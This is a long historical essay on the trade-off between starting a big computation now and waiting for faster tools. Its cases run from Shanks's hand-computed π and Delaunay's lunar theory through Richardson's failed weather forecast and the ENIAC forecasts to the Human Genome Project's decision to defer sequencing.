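People who calculated by hand had no trend in tool speed to plan around, whereas anyone who trains an AI model today can look up how fast chips have been improving. The tools for hand calculation changed little for most of a century, and then, within a few years of 1945, electronic computers did the same sums thousands of times as fast. Before that jump, the best plan under the formula was to start at once, because if a tool's speed will not double in any foreseeable time, the break-even length is longer than any job.

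### William Shanks and the digits of π

William Shanks, an English amateur mathematician who ran a boarding school, published π to 707 decimal places in 1873. Nobody published a longer value until the 1940s, when D. F. Ferguson recalculated π with a desk calculator and found that Shanks had made a mistake. ProofWiki's *Definition:Pi/Historical Note/Modern Developments* puts the first wrong digit at the 528th place. Shanks had calculated the 527 correct places by 1853, so the digits he added over the next twenty years were all wrong.

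Shanks used a formula from 1706 by John Machin:

π = 16·arctan(1/5) − 4·arctan(1/239)

Each arctangent is calculated from the series arctan x = x − x³/3 + x⁵/5 − …, and each term requires a long division. In the first series, each term is a little less than 1/25 of the one before, so it adds about 1.4 correct digits. Reaching 707 places takes about 500 terms of the first series and 150 of the second, and Shanks had to carry each term to more than 700 places. The number of terms and the length of each division both grow in proportion to the number of digits, so the work grows roughly as the square of the number of digits.

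In 1949 four people ran the same kind of calculation on ENIAC, an electronic computer that the University of Pennsylvania had built for the US Army. Reitwiesner (1950), in *An ENIAC determination of π and e*, published more than 2,000 places of π (2,037 in most accounts, 2,035 in some). The run took 70 hours, and Petzold (2008), in *Even Before I Was Born*, quotes a 1952 textbook that called it "voluntary week-end work". Because the work grows roughly with the square of the number of places, 707 places take about an eighth as much work as 2,037, so ENIAC could have done Shanks's calculation, without his mistake, in eight or nine hours.

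ENIAC clearly overtook Shanks, but only 67 years after he died, so waiting would have meant giving up the project. It is harder to say what anyone lost or gained by his work. The London mathematician Augustus De Morgan counted the digits in an earlier version and found that 7 appeared only 44 times in 608 figures, where chance would give about 61, though the last 80 of those figures were wrong. Reitwiesner explained that the mathematician John von Neumann had a similar interest in ENIAC's digits and wanted to measure how randomly they were distributed. The ENIAC team did not use Shanks's digits, because Ferguson had already replaced them, and the formulas it used were much older than Shanks.

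Ferguson's work is the better test of the wait calculation. Using a desk calculator, he reached 808 digits of pi in 1947 and, with John Wrench, 1,120 in 1949. ENIAC passed them that same year, and by the square rule it would have needed about 21 hours to match them. Ferguson and Wrench could have known about ENIAC, since the Army had shown it to the press in February 1946. But they had no right to use it, and the Army had not designed it for this sort of problem, as Wittenberg University (2013) points out. Their contribution was to correct Shanks before ENIAC could have done so.

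From then on, computers improved at a measurable rate. In 1954 IBM's NORC calculated just over 3,000 digits in 13 minutes. Allowing for the extra digits, that is about 740 times ENIAC's speed after five years, or a doubling roughly every six months. *Calculation of π to 100,000 decimals* (Shanks and Wrench, 1962) reported about fifty times as many digits as ENIAC had produced. (This is Daniel Shanks, not William Shanks, who had calculated π by hand.) Anyone in the early 1950s planning a π calculation that would take more than about nine months would have finished sooner by waiting for a faster machine.

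### Delaunay's theory of the Moon

The Sun's gravity disturbs the Moon's path around the Earth, and no simple formula gives the Moon's position. Nineteenth-century astronomers approximated it with long sums of sines and cosines. The French astronomer Charles Delaunay derived such a sum entirely in letters, putting in measured numbers only at the end. Anyone with a better measurement, such as of the shape of the Moon's orbit, could then insert it without repeating the derivation. This required an enormous amount of algebra. According to Olley's *A task that exceeded the technology*, Delaunay worked on it for 20 years and published it in 1860 and 1867, in two volumes with 1,800 pages and about 800 trigonometric terms.

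Sailors and almanac makers got little from Delaunay's theory of the Moon's motion. His rival Peter Hansen substituted numbers early in his calculation and had full predictions by 1857, but nobody produced predictions from Delaunay's theory until 1911. By then E. W. Brown had published a more accurate theory, after 14 years of work. Delaunay's method also became very laborious at higher levels of precision, where he resorted to estimating the remaining terms by extrapolation. The American astronomer George William Hill admired the method at first, but gave up on it for this reason and invented another, which Brown developed.

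In 1970 André Deprit, Jacques Henrard and Arnold Rom, of Boeing's research laboratories in Seattle, repeated Delaunay's derivation with a program that handled algebraic symbols. Their 1971 paper gives no running time. People usually repeat a figure of about 20 hours, which leaves out the time the three spent writing the program.

Delaunay's first stage was to simplify the Hamiltonian, the expression for the system's energy from which its motion follows. The computer found one faulty addition there. He then turned the result into formulas for the Moon's position, and here Deprit, Henrard and Rom (1971), in *Analytical Lunar Ephemeris*, listed many more corrections:

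| Quantity | Corrections |
|---|---|
| Motion of the perigee (the Moon's closest point to the Earth) | 4 |
| Motion of the node (where the orbit crosses the plane of the Earth's orbit) | 3 |
| Longitude | 49 |
| Latitude | 45 |
| Parallax (which gives the distance) | 0 |

Some of the errors in the first two rows may come from the faulty addition. The errors affect 38 of the 460 trigonometric terms in longitude and 35 of the 423 in latitude, so about 92% of each list needed no correction. Deprit and colleagues called the errors "relatively very few". That holds only for terms up to what Delaunay called the seventh order, where the order is the number of small quantities multiplied together in a term. The French astronomer Henri Andoyer had claimed in 1901 that most of the higher-order terms in Delaunay's longitude were wrong, and spot checks on the computer supported his claim.

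The comparison also tested the program. An independent mathematical test would have required another major programming effort, so Deprit and colleagues checked their output against Delaunay's printed results term by term. The two calculations, done a century apart by different methods, agreed on hundreds of terms, which is good evidence for both.

Delaunay's algebra later proved useful for testing computer algebra systems. An abstract from the Canadian Mathematical Society describes his solution as a test bed for these systems in the 1970s, and the documentation of one of them, REDUCE, uses the first stage of a Delaunay theory as a test problem. Astronomers also applied his formulas to the outer moons of Jupiter and to spacecraft orbiting the Moon.

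A successor with a computer got the same answer as Delaunay with far less labour, and almost nobody had used Delaunay's predictions in between. On those grounds, his is the strongest case for waiting among the hand calculations, but he could not have waited for the computer result himself because it came about a century after his death.

The tables from Brown's lunar theory, published in 1919, became the source of the Moon's position in national almanacs, and the British and American almanacs relied on the theory until 1984. Two people working from the tables could calculate two positions a day, just fast enough to keep up with the Moon. Leslie Comrie, who oversaw the British almanac calculations, moved the tables onto punched cards. In 1948 the astronomer Wallace Eckert, Brown's former student, used an IBM machine to calculate a position directly from the theory in eight minutes. Each better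 tool still needed Brown's equations as input. Schmidt later adapted the hand method to a computer in *The Main Problem of Lunar Theory Solved by the Method of Brown*, first recovering Brown's results and then refining them.

After these two, astronomers almost completely abandoned such derivations until computers arrived. In *Algebraic Manipulations on Computers for Lunar and Planetary Theories*, Henrard attributed this to the huge amount of algebra involved.

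In the 1960s Eckert began redoing Brown's derivation to greater accuracy, and his assistants were still working on it five years after he died in 1971. By then other astronomers had produced new theories on faster computers. Eckert's colleague Martin Gutzwiller compared the work with these theories, found that Eckert's rule for choosing terms had left out some that mattered, and decided not to publish it. The project took about ten years, far longer than the break-even length for computers that were doubling in speed every year or two.

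### The Mathematical Tables Project

Before pocket calculators, a scientist who needed the value of an exponential or a logarithm looked it up in a printed table. The Mathematical Tables Project began producing such tables in New York in 1938, under the physicist Arnold Lowan and the mathematician Gertrude Blanch. The Works Progress Administration, the US government's relief agency for the unemployed, paid for the project. The project employed 450 clerks, and Columbia University Press published 28 volumes of its tables.

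Most of the clerks knew little mathematics, so Blanch and her colleagues broke each calculation into steps that needed only ordinary arithmetic. They printed worksheets that clerks filled in one step at a time, and they sorted the clerks into groups that added, subtracted, multiplied or divided. The clerks wrote positive numbers in black and negative ones in red, and wall posters told them what to do with each combination of colours. Clerks who had never used negative numbers could therefore help tabulate functions without needing to understand them.

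The staff repeated calculations and also checked the finished columns for errors by differencing, which means subtracting each number from the next, then doing the same to the results, and so on. For the cubes of 1 to 8 (1, 8, 27, 64, 125, 216, 343, 512), the third differences are all 6. If a clerk had written 126 instead of 125, the third differences would be 6, 7, 3, 9 and 5, and the irregularity would reveal the error.

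| Column | Correct table | With one wrong entry |
|---|---|---|
| Values | 1, 8, 27, 64, 125, 216, 343, 512 | 1, 8, 27, 64, 126, 216, 343, 512 |
| Third differences | 6, 6, 6, 6, 6 | 6, 7, 3, 9, 5 |

When a table is checked by taking third differences, a mistake of 1 in a single entry changes four neighbouring differences by up to 3, so the checker can see roughly where the mistake is. The method works for any smooth function, and the checker does not need to know the right answer.

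Within ten years of the New York project's start, researchers at Harvard were producing tables automatically on the Mark I, an electromechanical computer. The New York project looks wasteful only if judged by how much labour it used, because its sponsors wanted to employ people during the Depression and a labour-saving tool would have defeated that purpose. People also used the tables straight away, including wartime navigators, and scientists went on consulting printed tables until electronic calculators became cheap in the 1970s.

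When the relief agency closed in 1943, the project carried on with war work and later became part of the National Bureau of Standards. Milton Abramowitz and Irene Stegun, who had both worked on the project, edited the Bureau's *Handbook of Mathematical Functions*, published in 1964. Numerical tables filled more than half of its pages, and the rest held formulas, approximations and advice on how to calculate each function. In 2010 the Bureau's successor put a new version online, which extended the formulas but dropped the number tables because computers had made them unnecessary. People who write software for these functions still use the mathematics published alongside the tables.

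The project also tested methods that computers would later run. In 1947 nine of its clerks used the simplex method, George Dantzig's new procedure for finding the best choice under a set of limits, to look for the cheapest diet that met a person's nutritional needs. The problem had nine equations and 77 unknowns, and it took them 120 working days in total. In this early trial, the clerks showed that the method worked on a problem of realistic size, before there were computers that could easily run it. Blanch went on to direct numerical analysis for a computing group at the University of California, Los Angeles.

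### Could anyone have forecast the computer?

The idea of a calculating machine was older than any of these projects. Charles Babbage began work on a mechanical calculating engine in 1822, and in the early 1840s, before Delaunay and Shanks did their main work, Ada Lovelace described how his more general design, the Analytical Engine, could calculate a sequence of numbers step by step. But Babbage never finished either machine, and a person who put off a calculation in 1850 to wait for such a machine would have waited about a century. The wait calculation requires a rate of improvement, which can't be worked out just from knowing that a machine is possible.

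Past records for calculating π would have badly misled a forecaster, because they showed no sign of the jump that came with electronic computers. Shanks had 527 correct digits in 1853 and Ferguson had 808 in 1947. By the square rule, the largest calculation grew by a factor of about 2.35 in those 94 years, which implies a doubling time of 76 years and a break-even length of about 110 years. ENIAC's run in 1949 was more than six times as large as Ferguson's. Few people tried to break the record between 1853 and 1947, so it is only a rough measure of how fast anyone could calculate.

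By the 1930s, an informed observer had better clues and could have predicted that machines would take over a lot of routine arithmetic. Eckert was using punched-card machines to calculate the orbits of asteroids, and in 1937 he helped to set up a computing bureau at Columbia University, a year before the Mathematical Tables Project began in the same city. The speed of electronics was harder to foresee. In an interview quoted by Columbia University, his colleague Eleanor Krawitz Kolchin remembered Eckert telling her that everybody would one day have a computer on their desk. She placed the conversation in the early 1950s, when electronic computers were already running.

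### Firing tables and the end of the war

In the Second World War, the US Army knew an electronic computer was being developed because it was paying for it. The Army needed firing tables, which told gunners how to aim for a given range under different conditions of wind, air and ammunition. One table required about 3,000 trajectories. To calculate each one, a person split the shell's flight into many short intervals and worked out the effect of gravity and air resistance over each interval, which took a long time. The American astronomer Forest Ray Moulton had developed this method for ballistic tables in the First World War, and Lewis Fry Richardson had used a similar one to calculate a weather forecast by hand.

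Accounts of the time needed to calculate a trajectory vary somewhat. The table lists the usual figures for a 60-second flight. The differential analyzer was a mechanical device that solved trajectory equations with rotating shafts and wheels.

| Tool | One trajectory | 3,000 trajectories |
|---|---|---|
| Person with a desk calculator | about 20 hours | 60,000 hours |
| Differential analyzer | about 15 minutes | 750 hours |
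| ENIAC | about 30 seconds | 25 hours |

ENIAC calculated a shell's trajectory about 2,400 times as fast as a person, and in less time than a real shell would take to land. The Army signed the contract for it in 1943, but engineers did not run its first large problem, a calculation for the hydrogen bomb, until December 1945, three months after Japan's formal surrender. Every firing table that American gunners used in the war therefore came from older methods.

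If the Army had stopped computing in 1943 to wait for ENIAC, its gunners would have had no new firing tables for the rest of the war. In the deadline version of the wait calculation, a faster tool helps only during the time left before the deadline, and ENIAC was not ready until after the war.

Nobody in 1943 knew when the war would end. If it had lasted a few more months, waiting for ENIAC would have looked much better on paper. In a month of uninterrupted running, ENIAC would have calculated about 86,000 trajectories, enough for nearly 30 tables and as much as 100 people could do in about seven years. The machine broke down often, but even a quarter of that output would have been remarkable. Guns already in the field still needed tables at once, so the Army kept its human computers at work while it paid for the machine. This cost more than either choice alone, but it was the right decision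 given what the Army knew at the time.

ENIAC's designers built it around the step-by-step method that people were already using to calculate by hand, and the Army chose the machine's first six programmers from the women who had been calculating trajectories. They knew the order of the operations and could tell when a result was wrong. After the war, the Army moved ENIAC to its Ballistic Research Laboratory in Maryland. According to a forum post, *ENIAC's 75th anniversary*, the laboratory allowed people to use it for pure research, which is how the four operators could spend a weekend calculating digits of π.

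## Weather forecasts computed by hand, then by the first computers

In 1950, a group of meteorologists from Princeton used ENIAC to calculate the first computer weather forecasts. Lewis Fry Richardson, an English scientist, had tried to calculate a forecast by hand during the First World War and described the attempt in his 1922 book *Weather Prediction by Numerical Process*. Unlike Shanks and Delaunay, who got most of their results right, Richardson was wrong by a factor of more than a hundred, so any value his forecast had for later meteorologists lay in its method and in what they could learn from its failure.

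### Richardson's method

British forecasters of the time looked through an index of old weather maps for one that resembled the current map, and expected the weather to develop as it had before. Peter Lynch, a meteorologist at University College Dublin, describes the alternative in a 2006 chapter also called *Weather Prediction by Numerical Process*. In 1904 the Norwegian Vilhelm Bjerknes had argued that a forecaster needs only an accurate picture of the current atmosphere and the physical laws by which one state of it leads to the next. Bjerknes listed seven equations but thought it impractical to solve them by arithmetic. Felix Exner, in Vienna, simplified the problem drastically and in 1908 published a four-hour forecast that agreed reasonably well with observations, whereas Richardson kept the full set of equations.

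Richardson divided the atmosphere into columns, each three degrees of longitude wide and 200 kilometres from north to south, and cut each column into five layers. Seven numbers described the air in each cell: its pressure, temperature, density and water content, and the wind speed in three directions. He then replaced the equations with arithmetic on these numbers. For example, to find how steeply the pressure falls from west to east, a person subtracts the pressure in one cell from the pressure in the next and divides by the distance between them. The steeper the fall, the harder the pressure pushes the air, and this push gives the rate at which the wind is changing. Multiplying that rate by a time step of a few hours gives the change in the wind, and the new numbers are used to start the next step.

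Richardson finished developing the method in 1916 and then went to France as an ambulance driver, where he calculated an example between trips carrying the wounded. He chose 20 May 1910 because observers across Europe had measured the upper air around that date. Working mostly with a slide rule, he filled in 23 forms to calculate the changes over six hours in two columns over central Europe, one for pressure and one for winds. He calculated that the pressure at the ground would rise by 145 hectopascals (hPa), about a seventh of normal air pressure at sea level, but it actually changed by less than 1 hPa.

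The work took Richardson "the best part of six weeks", according to a passage from his book reprinted on the École normale supérieure's web page *Lewis Fry Richardson*. He thought that people with practice could work ten times as fast, so that 32 of them could keep pace with the weather in two columns, using three-hour steps. Three hours of work by 32 people is 96 hours, or 960 at Richardson's own speed, which fits into six weeks only if he worked day and night. Lynch thinks it more likely that he spent about ten hours a week on it for two years.

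Richardson estimated that 64,000 people would be needed to keep up with the weather for the whole globe, leaving out much of the tropics. He imagined them in a vast theatre, where a man on a tall pillar shone a pink light on regions that were running ahead and a blue light on those falling behind. Later analysis found the number too low, according to Google Arts & Culture's *Lewis Fry Richardson FRS*. One reason is that Richardson counted 3,200 columns for the globe, each 200 kilometres square, but the Earth's surface has room for about 12,750. At 16 people to a column, it would take about 200,000 people just to keep pace with the weather.

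### Why the forecast failed

The pressure at the ground is the weight of the air above it, so it rises when more air flows into a column than out. If the wind entered a column 200 kilometres wide at 11 metres per second on one side and left at 10 on the other, at every height, the column would hold about 11% more air after six hours and the pressure would rise by about 110 hPa. An error of one metre per second in the wind is therefore enough to produce a result as absurd as Richardson's.

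In the real atmosphere, air does not pile up like this for long, because any excess sets off waves that travel at about 300 metres per second, nearly the speed of sound, and carry it away. Wind and pressure are usually so close to balance that these waves are tiny. Richardson's starting data were out of balance, so his calculation included large waves unrelated to that day's weather. He calculated how fast the pressure was changing at one instant, while such a wave was passing, and multiplied that rate by six hours.

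Lynch compares this to forecasting the tide by watching one wave. If the water at the shore is rising by a metre a second as the wave comes in, someone who assumes it will keep rising at that rate for six hours will forecast a sea more than 21 kilometres deeper by the next high tide. Pressure can briefly change as fast as Richardson calculated. Meteorologists have recorded a fall of 4 hPa in five minutes, twice his rate, in an intense storm system, but no such change lasts for six hours.

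Richardson blamed errors in his starting winds, which was partly right, and his book includes five ways of smoothing the data. He did not mention the fast waves, but F. J. W. Whipple of the Met Office suggested in a review of the book that they might have contributed to the failure. The Austrian Max Margules had given a more general warning in 1904. According to Lynch (2004), in *Richardson's Forecast*, Margules had shown that any attempt to predict pressure from the flow of air into and out of a column was bound to fail.

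Lynch later tested the explanation by writing a computer program that used Richardson's grid, his starting data and his equations, apart from some minor physical processes. He ran it once with the data as Richardson had them and once after passing them through a digital filter, which removes fast oscillations. Lynch (2007), in *The origins of computer weather prediction and climate modeling*, gives these changes in pressure over six hours, in hPa:

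| Height | Richardson, by hand | Lynch's program, same data | Lynch's program, filtered data |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11.8 km | 48.3 | 48.5 | −0.2 |
| 7.2 km | 77.0 | 76.7 | −2.6 |
| 4.2 km | 103.2 | 102.1 | −3.0 |
| 2.0 km | 126.5 | 124.5 | −3.1 |
| Ground | 145.1 | 145.4 | −0.9 |

The middle columns agree closely, so Richardson made no serious arithmetic mistakes. The last column is strong evidence that the error came from the starting data, because Lynch changed nothing else. Lynch could make the comparison only because Richardson had printed his data and all 23 forms.

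An alternative to filtering out the fast waves is to take many short steps, so that the calculation follows each wave up and down and the errors largely cancel. Each step must be shorter than the time a wave takes to cross one grid cell, about 11 minutes on Richardson's grid. A six-hour forecast would then have taken more than 30 steps, and at the pace of his first attempt, computing just two columns would have taken over 30,000 hours. With such short steps, his theatre would have needed about three million people.

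### The forecasts on ENIAC

John von Neumann was building a computer at the Institute for Advanced Study in Princeton and considered weather forecasting an ideal problem for it. The US Navy paid for a meteorology project there from 1946, and Jule Charney, an American meteorologist, led it from 1948. The group first planned to use the full equations, as Richardson had, but a one-day forecast would have needed nearly a hundred short time steps. In *Numerical Integration of the Barotropic Vorticity Equation*, Charney, Fjørtoft and von Neumann (1950) called this a formidable number for the machine they had.

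They used a much simpler equation that has no fast waves at all:

d(ζ + f)/dt = 0

Here ζ (zeta) is the spin of a parcel of air relative to the ground, f is the spin it has because the Earth turns, and d/dt is the rate of change for that parcel as the wind carries it along. Under this equation, the total spin of each parcel stays the same. In the northern hemisphere, f increases towards the pole, so air that moves north must lose as much spin relative to the ground as it gains from the Earth.

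The model treats the atmosphere as a single layer and needs only the heights at which the pressure is 500 hPa, roughly halfway up the atmosphere by weight. The computer works out the winds and their spin from the slopes of that surface, calculates how the winds move the spin around, and finds the new heights that match. Because the model has no fast waves to follow, the group could lengthen its time steps from one hour to three and get practically the same forecast.

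Von Neumann's computer was behind schedule, so the group borrowed ENIAC from the Army. *The ENIAC Forecasts* (Lynch, 2008) reports that five meteorologists arrived in Maryland on 5 March 1950 and that the work went on for 33 days and nights with only short breaks. ENIAC could hold only about ten numbers in its working memory, so each time step took 14 punched-card operations, and the group used about 100,000 cards. A 24-hour forecast took about 24 hours to produce, much of it spent handling cards. Von Neumann estimated that the same calculations would have taken a person five years by hand.

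Two years later, the Princeton computer could make the same forecast in five minutes, nearly 300 times as fast as ENIAC. But the whole job had taken only about a month on the slower machine, so the group was right to borrow it.

The four forecasts started from weather maps of January and February 1949. Charney and colleagues called the first "uniformly poor" because it moved a storm over the United States much too slowly and distorted its shape. They found several good features in the second and thought the third even better. They could not judge the fourth properly because there were almost no observations over the Atlantic. Across the four forecasts, 16 of 20 low-pressure troughs moved too slowly.

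Lynch repeated the forecasts using modern reconstructions of the 1949 weather and compared them with the simplest possible forecast, that nothing will change. Lower numbers in the table are better. The height error is a typical error in metres, and the slope score measures errors in the slopes of the pressure surface, which largely determine the winds.

| Starting date (1949) | Height error, ENIAC method | Height error, no change | Slope score, ENIAC method | Slope score, no change |
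|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 January | 113 | 95 | 61 | 62 |
| 30 January | 99 | 115 | 46 | 63 |
| 31 January | 93 | 89 | 46 | 58 |
| 13 February | 82 | 81 | 39 | 50 |

The ENIAC method was better at heights on only one of the four dates but clearly better at slopes on three. Its skill was modest, though Charney recalled that the group was surprised the forecasts were so good. Research groups in several countries soon took up the method, and routine computer forecasts began within about five years. The single-layer equation remained useful to forecasters for almost a decade and often did better than early models with several layers.

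Charney sent the results to Richardson, who was in his late sixties. Richardson asked his wife Dorothy to look at the maps and judge, for each date, whether the computer's forecast was better than a forecast of no change. On average she judged the computer's forecasts slightly better. Richardson wrote back that the results were "an enormous scientific advance" on his own.

### What the 1950 group took from Richardson

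The Princeton group knew Richardson's work. Von Neumann had heard of it, and Charney had read some of the book. Lynch writes that people at the project's opening conference in August 1946 discussed the failed forecast at length. Both calculations divided the atmosphere into a grid and used arithmetic to step it forward in time. Charney later told the Royal Meteorological Society that the value of his own work vindicated Richardson's vision.

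But almost everything that made the 1950 forecasts work came from sources other than Richardson. In 1928 the mathematicians Courant, Friedrichs and Lewy published the rule that limits the time step, while working on a different problem. Von Neumann had been at Göttingen, where they worked, in the 1920s. Charney found a way to remove the fast waves from the equations while studying how large weather systems grow, and Carl-Gustaf Rossby had already used the single-layer equation in 1939 to study waves in the atmosphere. Weather balloons with radio transmitters now supplied regular measurements of the upper air. Von Neumann even devised a new method for the step that turns spin back into heights, because it suited ENIAC better than Richardson's.

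Richardson's result was useless as a forecast, and a computer completely surpassed it within his lifetime. He had worked out the method before he began the example, so he could have published the method alone and left the arithmetic to a later machine. But doing the arithmetic exposed the problem, and the Princeton group could study the failure before writing its own program.

Charney himself said that Richardson inspired the group, but the evidence that Richardson saved it time is much weaker and rests mainly on the 1946 discussion. Von Neumann already understood the rule that Richardson's time step had broken, so the group would probably have found the problem without the failed forecast, perhaps after some wasted work. The bad result also put other people off the subject after 1922, though they could have done little with the method before computers existed.

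His book had a clearer effect on later models. In 1966 the German and American weather services began routine forecasts with the full equations Richardson had used, and modern models control the fast waves partly by adjusting the starting data, as he had suggested. In 1955 the meteorologist Akira Kasahara could still buy a copy of the 1922 edition from its publisher, which had printed only 750. He and Warren Washington later built an early climate model that used Richardson's equation for the vertical movement of air.

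## The Human Genome Project and the falling cost of sequencing

The Human Genome Project aimed to read all of the roughly three billion chemical letters, or bases, in human DNA. Unlike Richardson, who worked through his example with the tools he had, its planners decided at the outset to put off most of the reading until it cost much less, and they budgeted for research to make it cheaper.

### Why the planners put off the sequencing

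*Sequencing* is reading the order of the bases in DNA. In the method most laboratories used in the 1980s, a technician copied a stretch of DNA many times in a solution containing a few altered bases, which stop the copying wherever they are added. If the altered base is an A, copies end at each position with an A, so their lengths show where the As are. The technician did the same for the other three bases, sorted the copies by length in a gel, and read off the order. One gel could show only 250 to 500 bases, so people had to sequence anything longer in overlapping pieces and fit them together.

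The National Research Council's *Mapping and Sequencing the Human Genome* (1988) advised the US government on whether to sequence the whole human genome. It estimated that a skilled worker could sequence 50,000 to 100,000 bases a year at $1 to $2 per base. Even at the faster rate and lower price, one genome would take 30,000 person-years and cost $3 billion.

The committee therefore recommended mapping the genome immediately and putting off large-scale sequencing. A map shows where genes and other landmarks lie along each chromosome. Making one also produces an ordered collection of copied DNA fragments, which researchers could use at once to hunt for disease genes and later for sequencing. Meanwhile, laboratories would run pilot projects on about a million consecutive bases and compete to improve their speed or scale by five to ten times. The committee put the budget at $200 million a year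 for 15 years and advised against building a few large sequencing centres yet.

Critics objected that less than about 5% of the genome codes for proteins, so it would be cheaper to sequence only those parts. The committee agreed that this made sense with the methods of 1988, but it expected that by the time large-scale sequencing began, sequencing everything would take less effort than picking out the genes first. The expected improvement in tools therefore changed what was worth sequencing as well as when to do it.

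Two years later, the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main US funder of medical research, and the Department of Energy set the 50-cent target in the first five-year plan, *Understanding Our Genetic Inheritance* (1990). The agencies put the cost at $2 to $5 a base, including preparing the DNA. This was more than the committee's figure, even though machines had improved, so nobody knew the price very precisely. The agencies would not consider sequencing even one whole human chromosome until the cost fell to the target.

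At 50 cents a base, the three billion bases would cost $1.5 billion, half of the planned 15-year budget. At $2 to $5, they would cost $6 billion to $15 billion. Laboratories had so far sequenced about five million human bases, less than 0.2 per cent of the genome. The goal for the first five years was to sequence another ten million, along with 20 million from simpler organisms such as yeast and a small worm, mostly to test and improve the technology.

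### When large-scale sequencing began

By 1993 the main worry had moved from price to speed. Collins and Galas wrote in *A New Five-Year Plan for the U.S. Human Genome Project* that the cost might fall to 50 cents per base by 1996, as planned, but that laboratories would still be too slow to sequence the whole genome. They set a goal of 50 million bases a year by 1998, for all organisms together. At that rate the human genome alone would have taken 60 years. To meet the project's target of finishing by 2005, laboratories would have had to average about 430 million bases a year from 1998.

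Collins and Galas wanted $100 million a year for sequencing technology alone. The whole project received $171 million in 1993 instead of the planned $219 million, so the agencies were spending less than their schedule assumed on technology that would shorten the wait.

According to *The Bermuda Triangle*, a history of the project's data-sharing rules, the NIH's genome centre opened a competition for larger pilot grants in late 1995. The pilots were supposed to complete about 3% of the human genome before more laboratories joined. *The human genome as the common heritage of humanity* dates the start of the main sequencing effort to 1998, eight years into the planned 15.

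The project met or beat the goals it had set by the end:

| Stage | Goal | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Map of inherited markers | 600 to 1,500 markers | 3,000 markers, September 1994 |
| Map of physical landmarks | 30,000 landmarks | 52,000, October 1998 |
| Sequencing capacity and cost | 500 million bases a year at under 25 cents each | Over 1,400 million a year at under 9 cents, November 2002 |
| Human sequence | 95% of the gene-containing part | 99% of that part, April 2003 |

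The cost of sequencing a base fell from between $2 and $5 in 1990 to under 9 cents in late 2002, so it halved at least once every 2.2 to 2.8 years. If the project had spent its full $200 million a year on sequencing at 1990 prices, the genome would have taken 30 to 75 years. By the wait formula, the best plan would have been to wait eight to ten years and then sequence for three or four, finishing between mid-2002 and mid-2003.

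That is very close to what happened, but the match makes the calculation look more accurate than it is. The halving time comes from a price that the project reached in 2002 and nobody knew in 1990, and only part of the budget went on sequencing. The planners did not need a precise forecast, though, because a job of 30 years or more is so far past break-even that some delay would have helped even if the price had halved only every ten years.

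### Celera's attempt to overtake

In 1998 Craig Venter, a biologist who had worked on the public project, set up a company called Celera Genomics and announced that it would sequence the human genome in three years. That would have been four years ahead of the public project, and he said it would be cheaper too. Celera planned to skip the mapping stage and use a method called whole-genome shotgun sequencing:

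1. Break many copies of the whole genome into short fragments at random places.
2. Copy each fragment in bacteria, to get enough DNA to work with.
3. Read about 500 bases from each end of each fragment, and record which two reads came from the same fragment.
4. Use a computer to find reads that overlap and join them. For example, GATTACAGG and ACAGGCTTA share ACAGG, so they join to make GATTACAGGCTTA.
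5. Use the paired reads to put the joined stretches in order. If one read of a pair falls in one stretch and its partner in another, the two stretches must be neighbours, and the known length of the fragment shows how far apart they are.

Because the reads land at random, some bases are read many times and others not at all. If the total length of the reads is c times the length of the genome, the chance that no read covers a particular base is e^(−c).

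| Coverage, c | Share of bases missed | Bases missed out of three billion |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 5% | 149 million |
| 5 | 0.7% | 20 million |
| 10 | 0.005% | 136,000 |

The 1988 committee had compared ways of sequencing a single large piece of DNA. It found that each base needs to be read about three times if the fragments are in a known order, but about ten times if they are random. Shotgun sequencing therefore requires roughly three times as much reading, but avoids the work of ordering fragments beforehand. This is uneconomical when reading costs dollars per base, but it becomes more worthwhile as reading gets cheaper and computers get faster, while ordering fragments still takes people's time.

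Repeated sequences are the main difficulty, because the human genome contains many near-identical stretches longer than a single read, and a computer can't tell from overlaps alone which copy a read came from. The public project limited this problem by cutting the genome into pieces of about 150,000 bases and working on each piece separately, so repeats from elsewhere could not get mixed in. The 1988 committee had ruled out starting a large genome from random short fragments, partly because they would leave millions of gaps. *Life Will Never Be the Same* (Strivens, 2000) reported from a conference that, as late as May 2000, researchers still disagreed about whether the shotgun method would work on a genome as large as the human one.

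The public project responded to Celera's announcement by asking for more money and concentrating on a rough draft, to be finished later. By the May 2000 conference, it had drafted 85% of the genome. The two groups published their drafts in the same week in February 2001, so Celera, which had started about eight years later, had caught up with the public project but not passed it. The competition also sped up the rest of the work. *Human Genome Research*, a Department of Energy web page, gave 2003 as the completion date, two years earlier than previously planned.

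As *Genomic Approaches to the Genetics of Alcoholism* describes, Celera combined its own reads with data from the public project, whose laboratories had agreed to release new sequence daily. In 2002 three leaders of the public project, Robert Waterston, Eric Lander and John Sulston, argued in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* (PNAS) that Celera's result therefore did not really test the shotgun method. Celera had cut the public sequence into short pieces before giving it to its computer program, but the pieces were evenly spaced, and each overlapped the next by half. Celera's scientists replied in the same journal that their own paired reads had put the genome together.

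By the formula for missed bases, random reads at twofold coverage miss about 13.5% of the bases and leave many gaps. Evenly spaced pieces at the same coverage miss nothing, and each overlaps the next by half its length, so a program can rebuild long stretches from them. This supports the public side's criticism of the 2001 draft, which can't show what Celera would have produced alone. It is not an argument against Celera's method, which scientists later used on other large genomes.

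Celera therefore benefited from starting late partly because others had started early. The public project released data daily, giving Celera data it would otherwise have had to produce itself or do without. Developers have since used such public data to train AI models.

### What a genome costs now

*Challenges, Solutions, and Quality Metrics of Personal Genome Assembly* describes the Human Genome Project as a $3 billion project. The budget also paid for maps, other organisms' genomes and new technology, so the sequence itself cost less than $3 billion. According to the US genome institute's records, sequencing a human genome cost roughly $100 million in 2001 and under $1,000 by the early 2020s. On average, the cost halved about every 15 months. Most of the fall came after 2007, when laboratories began to use machines that read millions of fragments at once.

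Sequencing a human genome now costs far less than it did the first time, but most of today's cheap genomes depend on that first one. Laboratories usually match short reads of a new person's DNA against a finished reference sequence and look for differences, rather than assembling the genome from scratch. The 1990 planners foresaw this use and called the complete sequence a standard for comparing others. Anyone who had waited for the $1,000 genome would still have needed someone else to pay for the reference.

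### Do costs fall with time or with use?

In the wait formula, tools improve with time, as in Moore's law. Theodore Wright, an aircraft engineer, proposed a different pattern in 1936, in which the cost of making an aeroplane falls by a fixed percentage each time the total number built doubles. Economists call this an *experience curve*, and explain it by people getting better at making things as they make more of them. If a tool improves only with use, it will not improve while everyone waits.

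If m, w and B are constants, t is time and x is the total number of units produced so far, the two laws are

Moore's law: cost = B·e^(−mt)

Wright's law: cost = B·x^(−w)

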